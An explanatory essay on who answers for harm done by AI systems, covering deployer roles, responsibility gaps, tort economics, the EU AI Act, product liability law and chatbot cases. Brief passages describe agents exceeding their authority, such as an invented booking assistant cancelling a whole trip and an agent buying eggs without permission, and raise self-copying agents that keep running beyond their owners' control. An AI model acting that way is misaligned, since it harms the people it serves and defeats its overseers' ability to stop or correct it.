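# Deployer accountability for AI systems, and how open weights, agent chains and self-copying strain it

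## Who is the deployer of an AI system, and what does holding one accountable require?

Deployer accountability is the principle that the person or organisation which puts an artificial intelligence (AI) system to use, and keeps it running, should answer for the harm it does. Most current attempts to govern AI rely on some version of this principle. Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the policies of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI all assume there is an identifiable developer, deployer or operator whom others can sanction, correct or compel. That assumption is now under pressure from models that anyone can download, from AI systems that pass work to other AI systems, and from the prospect of systems that copy themselves and run without an owner.

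### A cancelled trip

In an invented case, a travel firm runs a booking assistant on its website. The firm rents access to a language model from an AI company rather than training its own, and has connected the model to its reservation system so that the assistant can look up, change and cancel bookings. A customer who has paid $2,000 for a trip asks the assistant to move her hotel stay by one night, but it cancels the whole trip. The fare is non-refundable, so she loses the $2,000.

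The AI company is the developer, the organisation that trains a model. It knows how the model did in tests and which mistakes the model tends to make, and it can retrain the model, warn its clients or stop serving them. It probably doesn't know about this customer or the firm's refund rules. The cloud company whose machines run the model is a host, a term that also covers sites from which people download models. The cloud company knows whose account it bills and can switch the machines off, but it cannot make the assistant ask before cancelling a trip.

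The travel firm is the deployer because it puts the system to use under its own authority and keeps it running. It wrote the assistant's instructions, chose which parts of the reservation system the model could reach, and decided that a cancellation needed no human approval. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) gives a similar example from web publishing, where a model may propose to delete an article. The system that people have built around the model determines whether the deletion goes through, whether anyone can undo it and whether a record remains. Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, argues that responsibility should follow the choices made in building that system.

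The user is whoever types the request, and the customer is whoever paid for the trip. Here they are the same person, but they would be different people if an office worker had booked the trip for a manager. The customer in this case knows best what she wanted, but she doesn't know how often the AI assistant misreads requests, and she can change little besides her wording.

According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), knowledge is typically scattered in this way, and nobody along the chain has the complete picture. Developers know a model's limits but not its eventual uses. The firms that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they shape it for the setting in which harm occurs.

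These names describe roles, and one company can hold several. An AI company that trains a model, runs it in its own data centres and offers it to the public as a chat service is developer, host and deployer at once. In everyday use, "deployer" can mean a company that adapts a model and sells the result to others, or one that uses the result in its own business. The EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly. Reed and colleagues explain that the Act's deployer is the party that uses the system, while the developer is called the "provider". They find this unhelpful, and keep "deployer" for the intermediary who adapts a model to a specific purpose. A travel firm that builds its own assistant on a rented model is close to the boundary between the Act's provider and deployer, which matters because the Act gives the two roles different duties.

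The booking assistant is an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps with little human direction. A person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, which is where this one went wrong. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, which here is the travel firm, even if the customer felt that the assistant was working for her. The model itself stays with its developer. Had the firm used an open-weight model, it could have downloaded the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), altered them and run the model on its own machines.

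### What it takes to hold the firm to account

Accountability, liability and moral responsibility overlap and are easily confused. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and possibly impose sanctions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies this definition to machine learning. For the travel firm, the forum might be the customer, a consumer regulator or a journalist. Being accountable means that the firm can be identified, has to explain what happened to the booking, and bears consequences for it.

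Liability is narrower, a legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. A firm can be liable without deserving blame, because strict liability applies no matter how much care the firm took. Under negligence, a firm is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care.

Moral responsibility is about blame and praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share: the person's conduct must have a causal connection to the outcome, she must have been able to know and weigh the possible consequences, and she must have been free to act otherwise. A programmer at the travel firm who knew that the assistant confused changes with cancellations, and kept quiet, would deserve blame. The customer would still send her claim to the firm, because it has the records and the money. Cooper and colleagues note that societies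 often hold a party accountable because it has money or can explain what happened, even when someone else did the damage.

The customer can hold the responsible party accountable only if four conditions are met. Someone must be able to find that party, and someone must be able to prove its part in the harm. The party must be able to change or stop the system, since otherwise the next customer may lose a trip in the same way. It must also be able to pay. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay the damages a court could award "judgment-proof", and the threat of a lawsuit does little to make such a party careful.

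This four-part test is meant to organize the argument. It doesn't come from a statute, and none of the authors discussed here sets it out in this form, though parts of it closely resemble existing ideas. Hu and Rong distinguish an "accountability gap", where nobody can identify a principal to address, from an "incapacitation gap", where the principal is known but cannot alter the running system. These are failures of the first and third conditions, respectively. Their example of an incapacitation gap comes from cryptocurrency rather than AI. A court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison, but the service kept operating on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that no single party runs. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing the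 risks of agents. They include traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility, which are close to the first three conditions, but none of the ten headings mentions money.

The travel firm easily meets every part of the test. Its name is on the website and on the customer's card statement. Its reservation log shows that the assistant issued the cancellation, and the saved chat shows that she asked for something else. The firm cannot retrain a model it rents, but it can make the assistant ask for confirmation, remove its ability to cancel reservations, or switch it off the same day. A working business can also afford to pay $2,000.

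Proof is the least straightforward of the four. The firm probably cannot say why the model cancelled. It could ask the model, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation may be plausible without necessarily being true. This hardly matters for the customer's purposes, because she needs to connect her loss to the firm's system, and the log shows that connection. If the firm believes the model was at fault, it can take the matter up with the developer, and the customer need not wait for the outcome.

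### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The suspicion that computers weaken accountability is much older than language models. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper by Cooper and colleagues, described four barriers to accountability. The best known is the problem of "many hands": when many people contribute to a system, it may be hard to say whose contribution did the harm. Nissenbaum found this problem at four levels. Organisations produce software without any one person making every decision. Within them, separate groups write separate modules, often on top of other people's code. The finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable, and it runs on hardware that has faults of its own.

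The standard illustration is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive radiation overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. The investigators Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

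Machine learning increases the number of people involved. One group chooses the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth monitors it in service, and the model they start from may itself be the work of many people at another company. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address, not an insurmountable barrier to knowledge. Nissenbaum's other three barriers have more to do with excuses. The travel firm might call the cancellation a "bug", as if no one could have prevented it. It might blame the computer, or it might point to a clause in its terms of service that disclaims all liability, which Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

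With many hands, somebody is responsible, but it is hard to work out who, and for how much. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that for some machines nobody is responsible, because it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. With an ordinary machine, the maker transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do. An operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results, and the maker is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. A machine that keeps learning in use disrupts this arrangement because its rules of behaviour change after it leaves the factory.

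Matthias's example is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a business meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The maker can say that the elevator had changed its own parameters since delivery, and that no one could have predicted or prevented this particular failure. Matthias argues that society cannot realistically do without such machines, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen. He concedes in a footnote, however, that the maker might still be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual did not properly advertise the dangers.

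Unlike Matthias's elevator, a rented language model such as the travel firm's usually keeps the same weights between updates, however many customers talk to it. But the firm still cannot predict what the model will do with a given request, so the same worry applies.

The main reply to Matthias builds on the concession in that footnote. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at the moment of the crash, but we still hold them responsible because they knew of the risk and chose to drive when they were free to stay at home. People who put unpredictable AI systems to use are in a similar position. They cannot predict when an accident will happen, but they know, or should know, roughly what kinds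 of accident are possible. The travel firm knew, or should have known, that AI assistants sometimes misread requests, and it let its assistant cancel trips without asking. The chapter acknowledges that this reply may leave a gap where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Other critics reach a similar conclusion by different arguments. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but he owes the parents an answer, and it would be callous to tell them that the matter had nothing to do with him. Kiener reasons that everyone who causes or contributes to a harm while obliged to guard against it is likewise answerable. With AI, that can mean engineers, testers, regulators and users together. He therefore sees an abundance of responsibility, which brings its own practical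 difficulties. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, hold that for some of these harms no one is to blame, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that societies had "already sleepwalked into a responsibility gap" much bigger than the one AI creates.

### The erosion argument

The reply to Matthias works only if someone chose to use the system with a fair idea of what could go wrong. In the travel case, that party has a website and a bank account, so it can be found and made to pay. A newer argument is that technical change is removing this party or putting it out of reach. Hu and Rong set out much of this argument in their account of decentralised AI. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) adds that agents can copy, split, merge and vanish, so the law must first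 identify which AI did the harm.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can alter the model and run it in private, so a person it harms may never find out who ran it. The developer also can no longer correct or recall the copies. When a task passes through a chain of agents, the harmful step can be so many handoffs away from any principal that nobody can prove whose agent or instruction caused it. And if a system can copy itself, earn money and pay for its own computing, it can keep running after its owner has lost control of it or disappeared, leaving nobody who can be found, can stop it or can compensate the people it harms.

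## How is deployer liability meant to make AI systems safer?

Making the travel firm pay for the cancelled trip compensates one customer and gives the firm a reason to protect future customers. A firm that expects to pay for its assistant's mistakes will compare that expense with the cost of preventing them. The case for deployer liability as a safety measure rests on this comparison, which lawyers and economists applied to barges, cars and power stations long before anyone applied it to AI.

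### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wanted accident law to minimize the combined cost of the harm accidents do and the expense of avoiding them. That means accepting some accidents, because preventing them would cost more than the damage they do. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests that the law should put the costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, whom lawyers call the "cheapest cost avoider".

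Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article, propose that a court decide only which party was better placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. The court doesn't have to work out which precautions were worth taking. The party it chooses pays however careful it was, and judges for itself which precautions are worth the money.

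With AI agents, the deployer often seems to be this party, because it picks the task, sets the agent's permissions, monitors the work and can stop it. Adding a confirmation step to the travel firm's assistant might take a programmer a day. The developer could train the model to misread fewer requests, but that would probably cost far more.

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that the cheapest avoider is generally the developer, which chooses the training data, the model's design and its safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through its prices. But Herbosch also argues that users who understand the risk should bear some of the blame, such as a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate.

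These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the answer depends on the precaution. The developer can most easily fix a flaw that every client would run into, while the deployer can most easily limit permissions and supervise the work. The choice is harder when one party knows about a risk and another can control it. The developer may know that its model confuses changes with cancellations, but only the travel firm can add the confirmation step. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court compare the developer's knowledge with the deployer's control, which is still a difficult judgment.

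If nobody is sure who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the costs on the party that can most easily strike a bargain to correct the mistake if they fall on the wrong party. This favours putting them on the travel firm rather than the customer. The customer has no dealings with the developer, but the firm has a contract with it and can ask for test results, a better model or a promise to cover certain losses. A small firm may still have little influence over a large AI company's standard terms.

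### How much care is enough?

Negligence law needs a measure of reasonable care, and the best-known one comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose. It sank with its cargo of flour.

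In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand held that the owner of the *Anna C* should have had someone aboard during working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the barge's sinking. An AI agent that runs all day with nobody checking what it does is in much the same position as the unattended barge.

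In the travel case, suppose a single fault could make the assistant cancel 500 trips worth $2,000 each, a harm of $1,000,000. If the chance of this is 2% a year, the expected harm is $20,000 a year. For $5,000 a year, the firm can have an employee approve large batches of cancellations, which cuts the chance to 1% and the expected harm to $10,000. The check costs less than the $10,000 of expected harm it prevents, so a firm that does without it is negligent under the Hand formula. A solvent firm that had to pay for the harm would buy the check anyway, because it would save an expected $5,000 a year.

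Calabresi and Hirschoff recall that Hand himself had warned, in an earlier case, that these factors were practically impossible to quantify. With a new AI model, P may be little more than a guess. But the deployer has more control over L. If the firm limits the assistant to 20 cancellations an hour, an hour's malfunction can cost customers at most $40,000, even if nobody understands the model well.

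### Negligence or strict liability?

The check still leaves a 1% chance each year that customers will lose $1,000,000. Under negligence, they bear that loss because the firm took reasonable care, whereas the firm would have to pay for it under strict liability.

The choice between these rules also affects how much of a risky activity people do. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) pointed out that drivers who can avoid liability by driving carefully will still drive too much, because each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk that the drivers don't pay for. In the travel example, running the assistant with the check costs the firm $5,000 a year under negligence and an average of $15,000 under strict liability. If the assistant brings in $12,000 a year, the firm will keep it under negligence and drop it under strict liability. By Shavell's measure,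 the firm should drop the assistant, because the $12,000 benefit is less than the combined $15,000 of supervision ($5,000) and expected harm ($10,000).

This argument is strongest when the victims are strangers, because customers who know the risk can allow for it when they compare prices, as diners might with food poisoning. But Shavell showed that if restaurants are not liable and diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, a restaurant gains nothing from being more careful than its rivals. Few travellers can tell which firm's assistant makes the most mistakes, so their choices give any one firm little reason to be more careful.

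The less predictable an AI system is, the more harm it may cause even after its deployer has taken every reasonable precaution. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had built safeguards to prevent such purchases. If a court found those safeguards reasonable, a negligence claim would fail and the reporter would bear the loss.

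A negligence standard can also discourage firms from looking for problems. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* notes that a company's own evidence of a risk may later help to prove that it was negligent to go ahead. The post proposes that whoever deploys a model should be liable as if they had taken its actions themselves. A strictly liable company pays for harm whether or not it knew of the risk, so it has more reason to investigate.

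The law professor Ryan Calo argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would instead have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while norms of reasonable practice are still emerging. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger tests and controls, as it has in computer security.

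Strict liability looks no more likely to succeed against an ordinary deployer. Courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, a restriction that Shavell (2018) criticises in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Because the activity must be uncommon, the legal case for strict liability would weaken as more businesses used agents, even though the total harm could grow.

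Negligence law may work better for unpredictable systems than its critics expect. A defendant can say that nobody could have foreseen the exact sequence of events that led to the harm. Cecil Abungu (2026) argues that this defence misallocates responsibility when its only basis is that the causal pathway was novel, complex or obscure. This resembles the reply to Matthias that the travel firm could foresee the kind of mistake, if not the particular booking. A victim also doesn't always have to explain how a model works. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone.

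It can be harder to prove that more care would have prevented the harm. If the travel firm skips the check and the assistant then cancels 500 trips, there is only a 50% chance that the check would have prevented it, because the check halves the risk. Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice, where courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance. They multiply the full harm by the probability that the defendant's negligence caused it, which here gives $500,000. A firm without the check would then expect to pay 2% of $500,000, or $10,000 a year. This equals the expected harm added by skipping the check and is twice what the check costs, so the firm still has a financial reason to use it.

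The main economic objection to strict liability is that it can stop people from doing useful things. Herbosch notes that early use of AI may bring benefits that neither developers nor users capture, such as fewer road accidents once self-driving cars have improved. Shavell's argument about activity works only if the person who runs the risk also receives the benefit. Suppose the assistant that brings in $12,000 a year also produces $5,000 of benefit for people who pay the firm nothing. Its total benefit of $17,000 is then more than the $15,000 it costs, but a strictly liable firm would still switch it off.

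Several legal scholars therefore resist a single strict rule for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes across-the-board strict liability, the standard courts apply to using dynamite or taming lions. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, a negligence standard for companies that develop and release large general-purpose models. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules to different uses of AI and kinds of harm. This seems economically sensible, because strict liability is most useful when an agent can badly hurt strangers and its deployer keeps most of the benefit. It is less useful when users understand the risk or much of the benefit goes to other people.

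### When the deployer cannot pay or nobody sues

So far the deployer has been able to pay the full $1,000,000. A much smaller travel firm might run the same assistant with only $100,000 to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm in this position treats any larger liability as a penalty equal to its assets. It faces very different numbers, even though its customers would suffer the same harm:

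| Yearly amounts if the deployer is strictly liable | Deployer able to pay $1,000,000 | Deployer with $100,000 to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the check | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected payment with the check | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Saving from the check | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the check | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Does the deployer buy it? | Yes | No |

The small firm skips the check because it would spend $5,000 to save $1,000. It is also too willing to use the assistant, since it expects to pay only $2,000 a year while the assistant causes $20,000 of expected harm.

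Shavell found that this problem is less pronounced under negligence. Under strict liability, the check only halves the firm's chance of having to pay, so it is worth buying only if the firm has more than $500,000 to lose. Under negligence, buying the check removes the firm's liability altogether, so the threshold falls to $250,000. A firm with $300,000 would buy the check under negligence but not under strict liability. The firm with $100,000 would not buy it under either rule.

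Shavell's comparison assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports that when care costs money, the ranking reverses and strict liability leads to greater care. The reversal doesn't occur in this example. If the firm pays for the check out of the assets it could lose, the threshold falls only to $495,000 under strict liability and stays at $250,000 under negligence.

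A deployer can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. Another commenter on the no-fault liability post predicts that individuals would set up a limited company solely to deploy their AI, so that the company rather than its owner would be liable. And if the possible harm is large enough, even a rich company cannot pay for it. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An agent that could shut down a national payment system might put a large deployer in the same position. Compulsory insurance can help, but Shavell warns that firms may take less care if insurers cannot observe their precautions.

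A deployer that cannot pay poses a different problem from one that cannot be found. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that earlier writers treated the two problems as one, and propose to separate them. If victims could trace the larger travel firm only one time in four, the check would save the firm $2,500 a year rather than $10,000, and the firm would not buy it. A court could restore the incentive by making the firm pay four times the harm whenever someone did trace it, provided the firm had the money. The higher damages would not further deter the small firm, which already stands to lose everything it has. No multiple would deter a deployer that is certain nobody can ever trace the harm to it.

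Liability can fail similarly when it is clear who caused the harm but each victim has lost very little. If the assistant overcharges 50,000 customers by $20 each, the total is again $1,000,000, but hardly anyone would go to court alone over $20. Unless the victims can combine their claims or a public authority acts for them, the firm has little financial reason to fix the fault.

These gaps are a traditional argument for safety regulation. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* identifies four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run. A regulator could require the small travel firm to have the check before anyone loses a trip, regardless of the firm's assets. But Shavell (1983),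 in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that regulation does not reduce risk appropriately either, because regulators know too little about the risk. For example, a regulator probably doesn't know how many cancellations an hour are normal for a given travel firm, while the firm can look it up in its own records.

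## What does the law now demand of companies that deploy AI?

The European Union uses both of the tools that Shavell compared, safety regulation and liability. Its AI Act imposes duties that apply before anyone is harmed, and its new Product Liability Directive determines who pays afterwards. The United States has no comparable federal statute and relies on ordinary liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable is "the best way to guarantee safety" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

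### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers, which Article 3 defines. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Someone who runs an agent as a hobby therefore has none of a deployer's duties, however capable the agent is.

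The travel firm probably holds both roles, because it put the booking assistant into service under its own name and also uses it. The AI company remains the provider of the underlying model.

Most deployer duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These fall into two groups. Annex III covers stand-alone uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other group is AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. A booking assistant is in neither group, so the travel firm's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. Telling them this does little to prevent the assistant from wrongly cancelling a trip.

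Suppose the same firm also buys software to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the firm's duties as a deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight of the software to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must check that the data is relevant and representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system to help decide about them.

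The firm must also monitor the software in operation. If it has reason to think that the software may pose a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The firm must keep the software's automatic logs for at least six months.

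These duties fit three of the four conditions fairly well. Logs help to prove what the system did, incident reports make it easier to find the company involved, and a deployer can only meet the duty to suspend use if it can stop the system. But the logging duty covers only logs "under their control", and if a firm rents its software, the vendor may hold most of them. Article 26 also contains nothing about compensation or insurance, and a fine doesn't compensate a rejected applicant. Under Article 99, a deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

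A deployer can also become a provider and take on that role's heavier duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system to a high-risk one. If the travel firm had told its general office chatbot to screen job applicants, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it. The original provider would then generally have to cooperate and give the firm the information it needed. Separate rules cover those who modify general-purpose models, and there are some exemptions for open-source systems.

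Almost none of the high-risk rules apply yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed them. The National Law Review warns companies against reading this as a broad pause. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendment rolled back nothing that already applied and lengthened the list of banned practices from eight to ten. The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as their starting date. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

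| AI Act rules | Who must comply | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight banned practices | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose model rules | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency rules, such as disclosing that a chatbot is AI | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Two new banned practices | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
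| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Because the Article 26 duties have been postponed, an employer in the EU can rank applicants with AI in December 2026 without owing any of them, although data protection and equality law still apply. Apart from the postponement, the Act has a limitation that is probably more serious for agents. It classifies systems by intended purpose, and a general office agent with access to email, payments and customer records has no single purpose to classify.

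### Who pays under EU law?

The Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product, a point that had long been disputed. According to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, this holds whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or reaches the customer as a service. An AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Information does not count as a product, so the directive does not cover an e-book that gives bad advice.

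The directive works best for physical harm. A landlord might use an AI agent to run the heating in a block of flats. If the agent turns the boilers off one freezing night and burst pipes ruin a tenant's furniture, the tenant can claim against the company that made the agent, but she has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

Most tenants would have little hope of proving a defect in a language model, so the law's drafters tried to make it easier. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, explains that an injured person who presents facts that make her claim plausible can ask the court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Chambers' *Defective by design* adds that courts also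 presume a defect when the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that type of harm, or when an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

A court can also presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions, for example by producing logs showing that the landlord had entered the wrong temperature settings.

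The directive also covers the case of Matthias's elevator, whose maker blamed changes the machine had made to itself after delivery. Courts judging whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A maker that still controls the software through updates cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later. It is uncertain how courts will define a defect in a system that everybody expects to make occasional mistakes. The legal standard is the safety people are entitled to expect, and one bad decision in 10,000 may or may not fall short of it.

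The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* notes that it also drops the old €500 threshold and the ceiling on liability. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it doesn't help the customer who lost her $2,000 trip. It doesn't cover discrimination either, so the rejected job applicant can't use it. Both would need some other claim. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves contract claims and national fault-based claims intact, and the obvious route for the customer is a claim under her contract with the travel firm.

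The directive also does little about deployers as such. The landlord chose to let an agent control the boilers unsupervised on a freezing night, but he manufactured nothing, so the tenant must rely on national law to claim against him. In most cases that means proving fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and under certain conditions would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

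The AI Act thus regulates deployers closely, at least on paper, but the EU's harmonised right to compensation applies mainly against manufacturers. Victims who want compensation from a deployer must rely mostly on national law, which differs across the 27 member states.

### American law and the missing employee

American victims usually sue for negligence, but they have an easier claim when a company's employee causes the harm. Under *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, however careful the employer itself was. If a clerk at the travel firm carelessly cancels the wrong trip, the firm pays even if it hired, trained and supervised the clerk perfectly.

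This doctrine is hard to apply to software. It makes an employer liable only if the employee herself committed a wrong, and a program cannot commit one because it has no legal duties. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. So if the booking assistant makes the same mistake as the clerk, a customer who sues in negligence must show that the firm itself was at fault. She could do that easily in the travel case, because the firm let the assistant cancel trips without confirmation. She could lose against a firm that had tested its assistant well and added sensible checks. A company that replaces clerks with software might therefore reduce its exposure to such claims without making fewer mistakes.

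The doctrine's limits would cause less trouble if courts extended it to AI by analogy. Employers aren't liable for an employee who goes off on a venture of her own, and companies might try to describe a rogue agent that way. But the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes a rogue agent as one that may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope. American courts have often held employers liable for employees who did their job by forbidden means, and such an agent looks much more like those employees than like one on a venture of her own.

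In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 introduced this rule as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts links the statute to a maxim that IBM wrote down in 1979, that a computer can't be held accountable. On this view, accountability falls on the people and organisations behind the computer.

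The statute creates no new liability, so a victim must still prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault. The maker of Matthias's elevator could no longer argue in a Californian court that the elevator caused the harm on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the elevator would do, which was always the stronger part of its defence. For a company that deploys a chatbot or an agent, in practice this shifts the dispute from what the machine "decided" to what the company knew when it switched the machine on.

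### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software

A small Canadian case shows that the barred defence was weak even without a statute. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him, wrongly, that he could book at full price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to another page of the website, which stated that the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt booked, flew and applied, but Air Canada refused to pay.

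In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had a duty to its customers to take reasonable care that the website was accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

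The decision has modest legal weight, since the tribunal handles small claims and doesn't bind other courts, though people often cite it as proof that companies answer for their chatbots. The case was also unusually easy because all four conditions held. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, the airline's name was on the website, and the sum was trivial for an airline. The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, so it never had to ask whether a chatbot resembles an employee. That approach works well for statements, but less obviously for an agent that does something on a stranger's computer.

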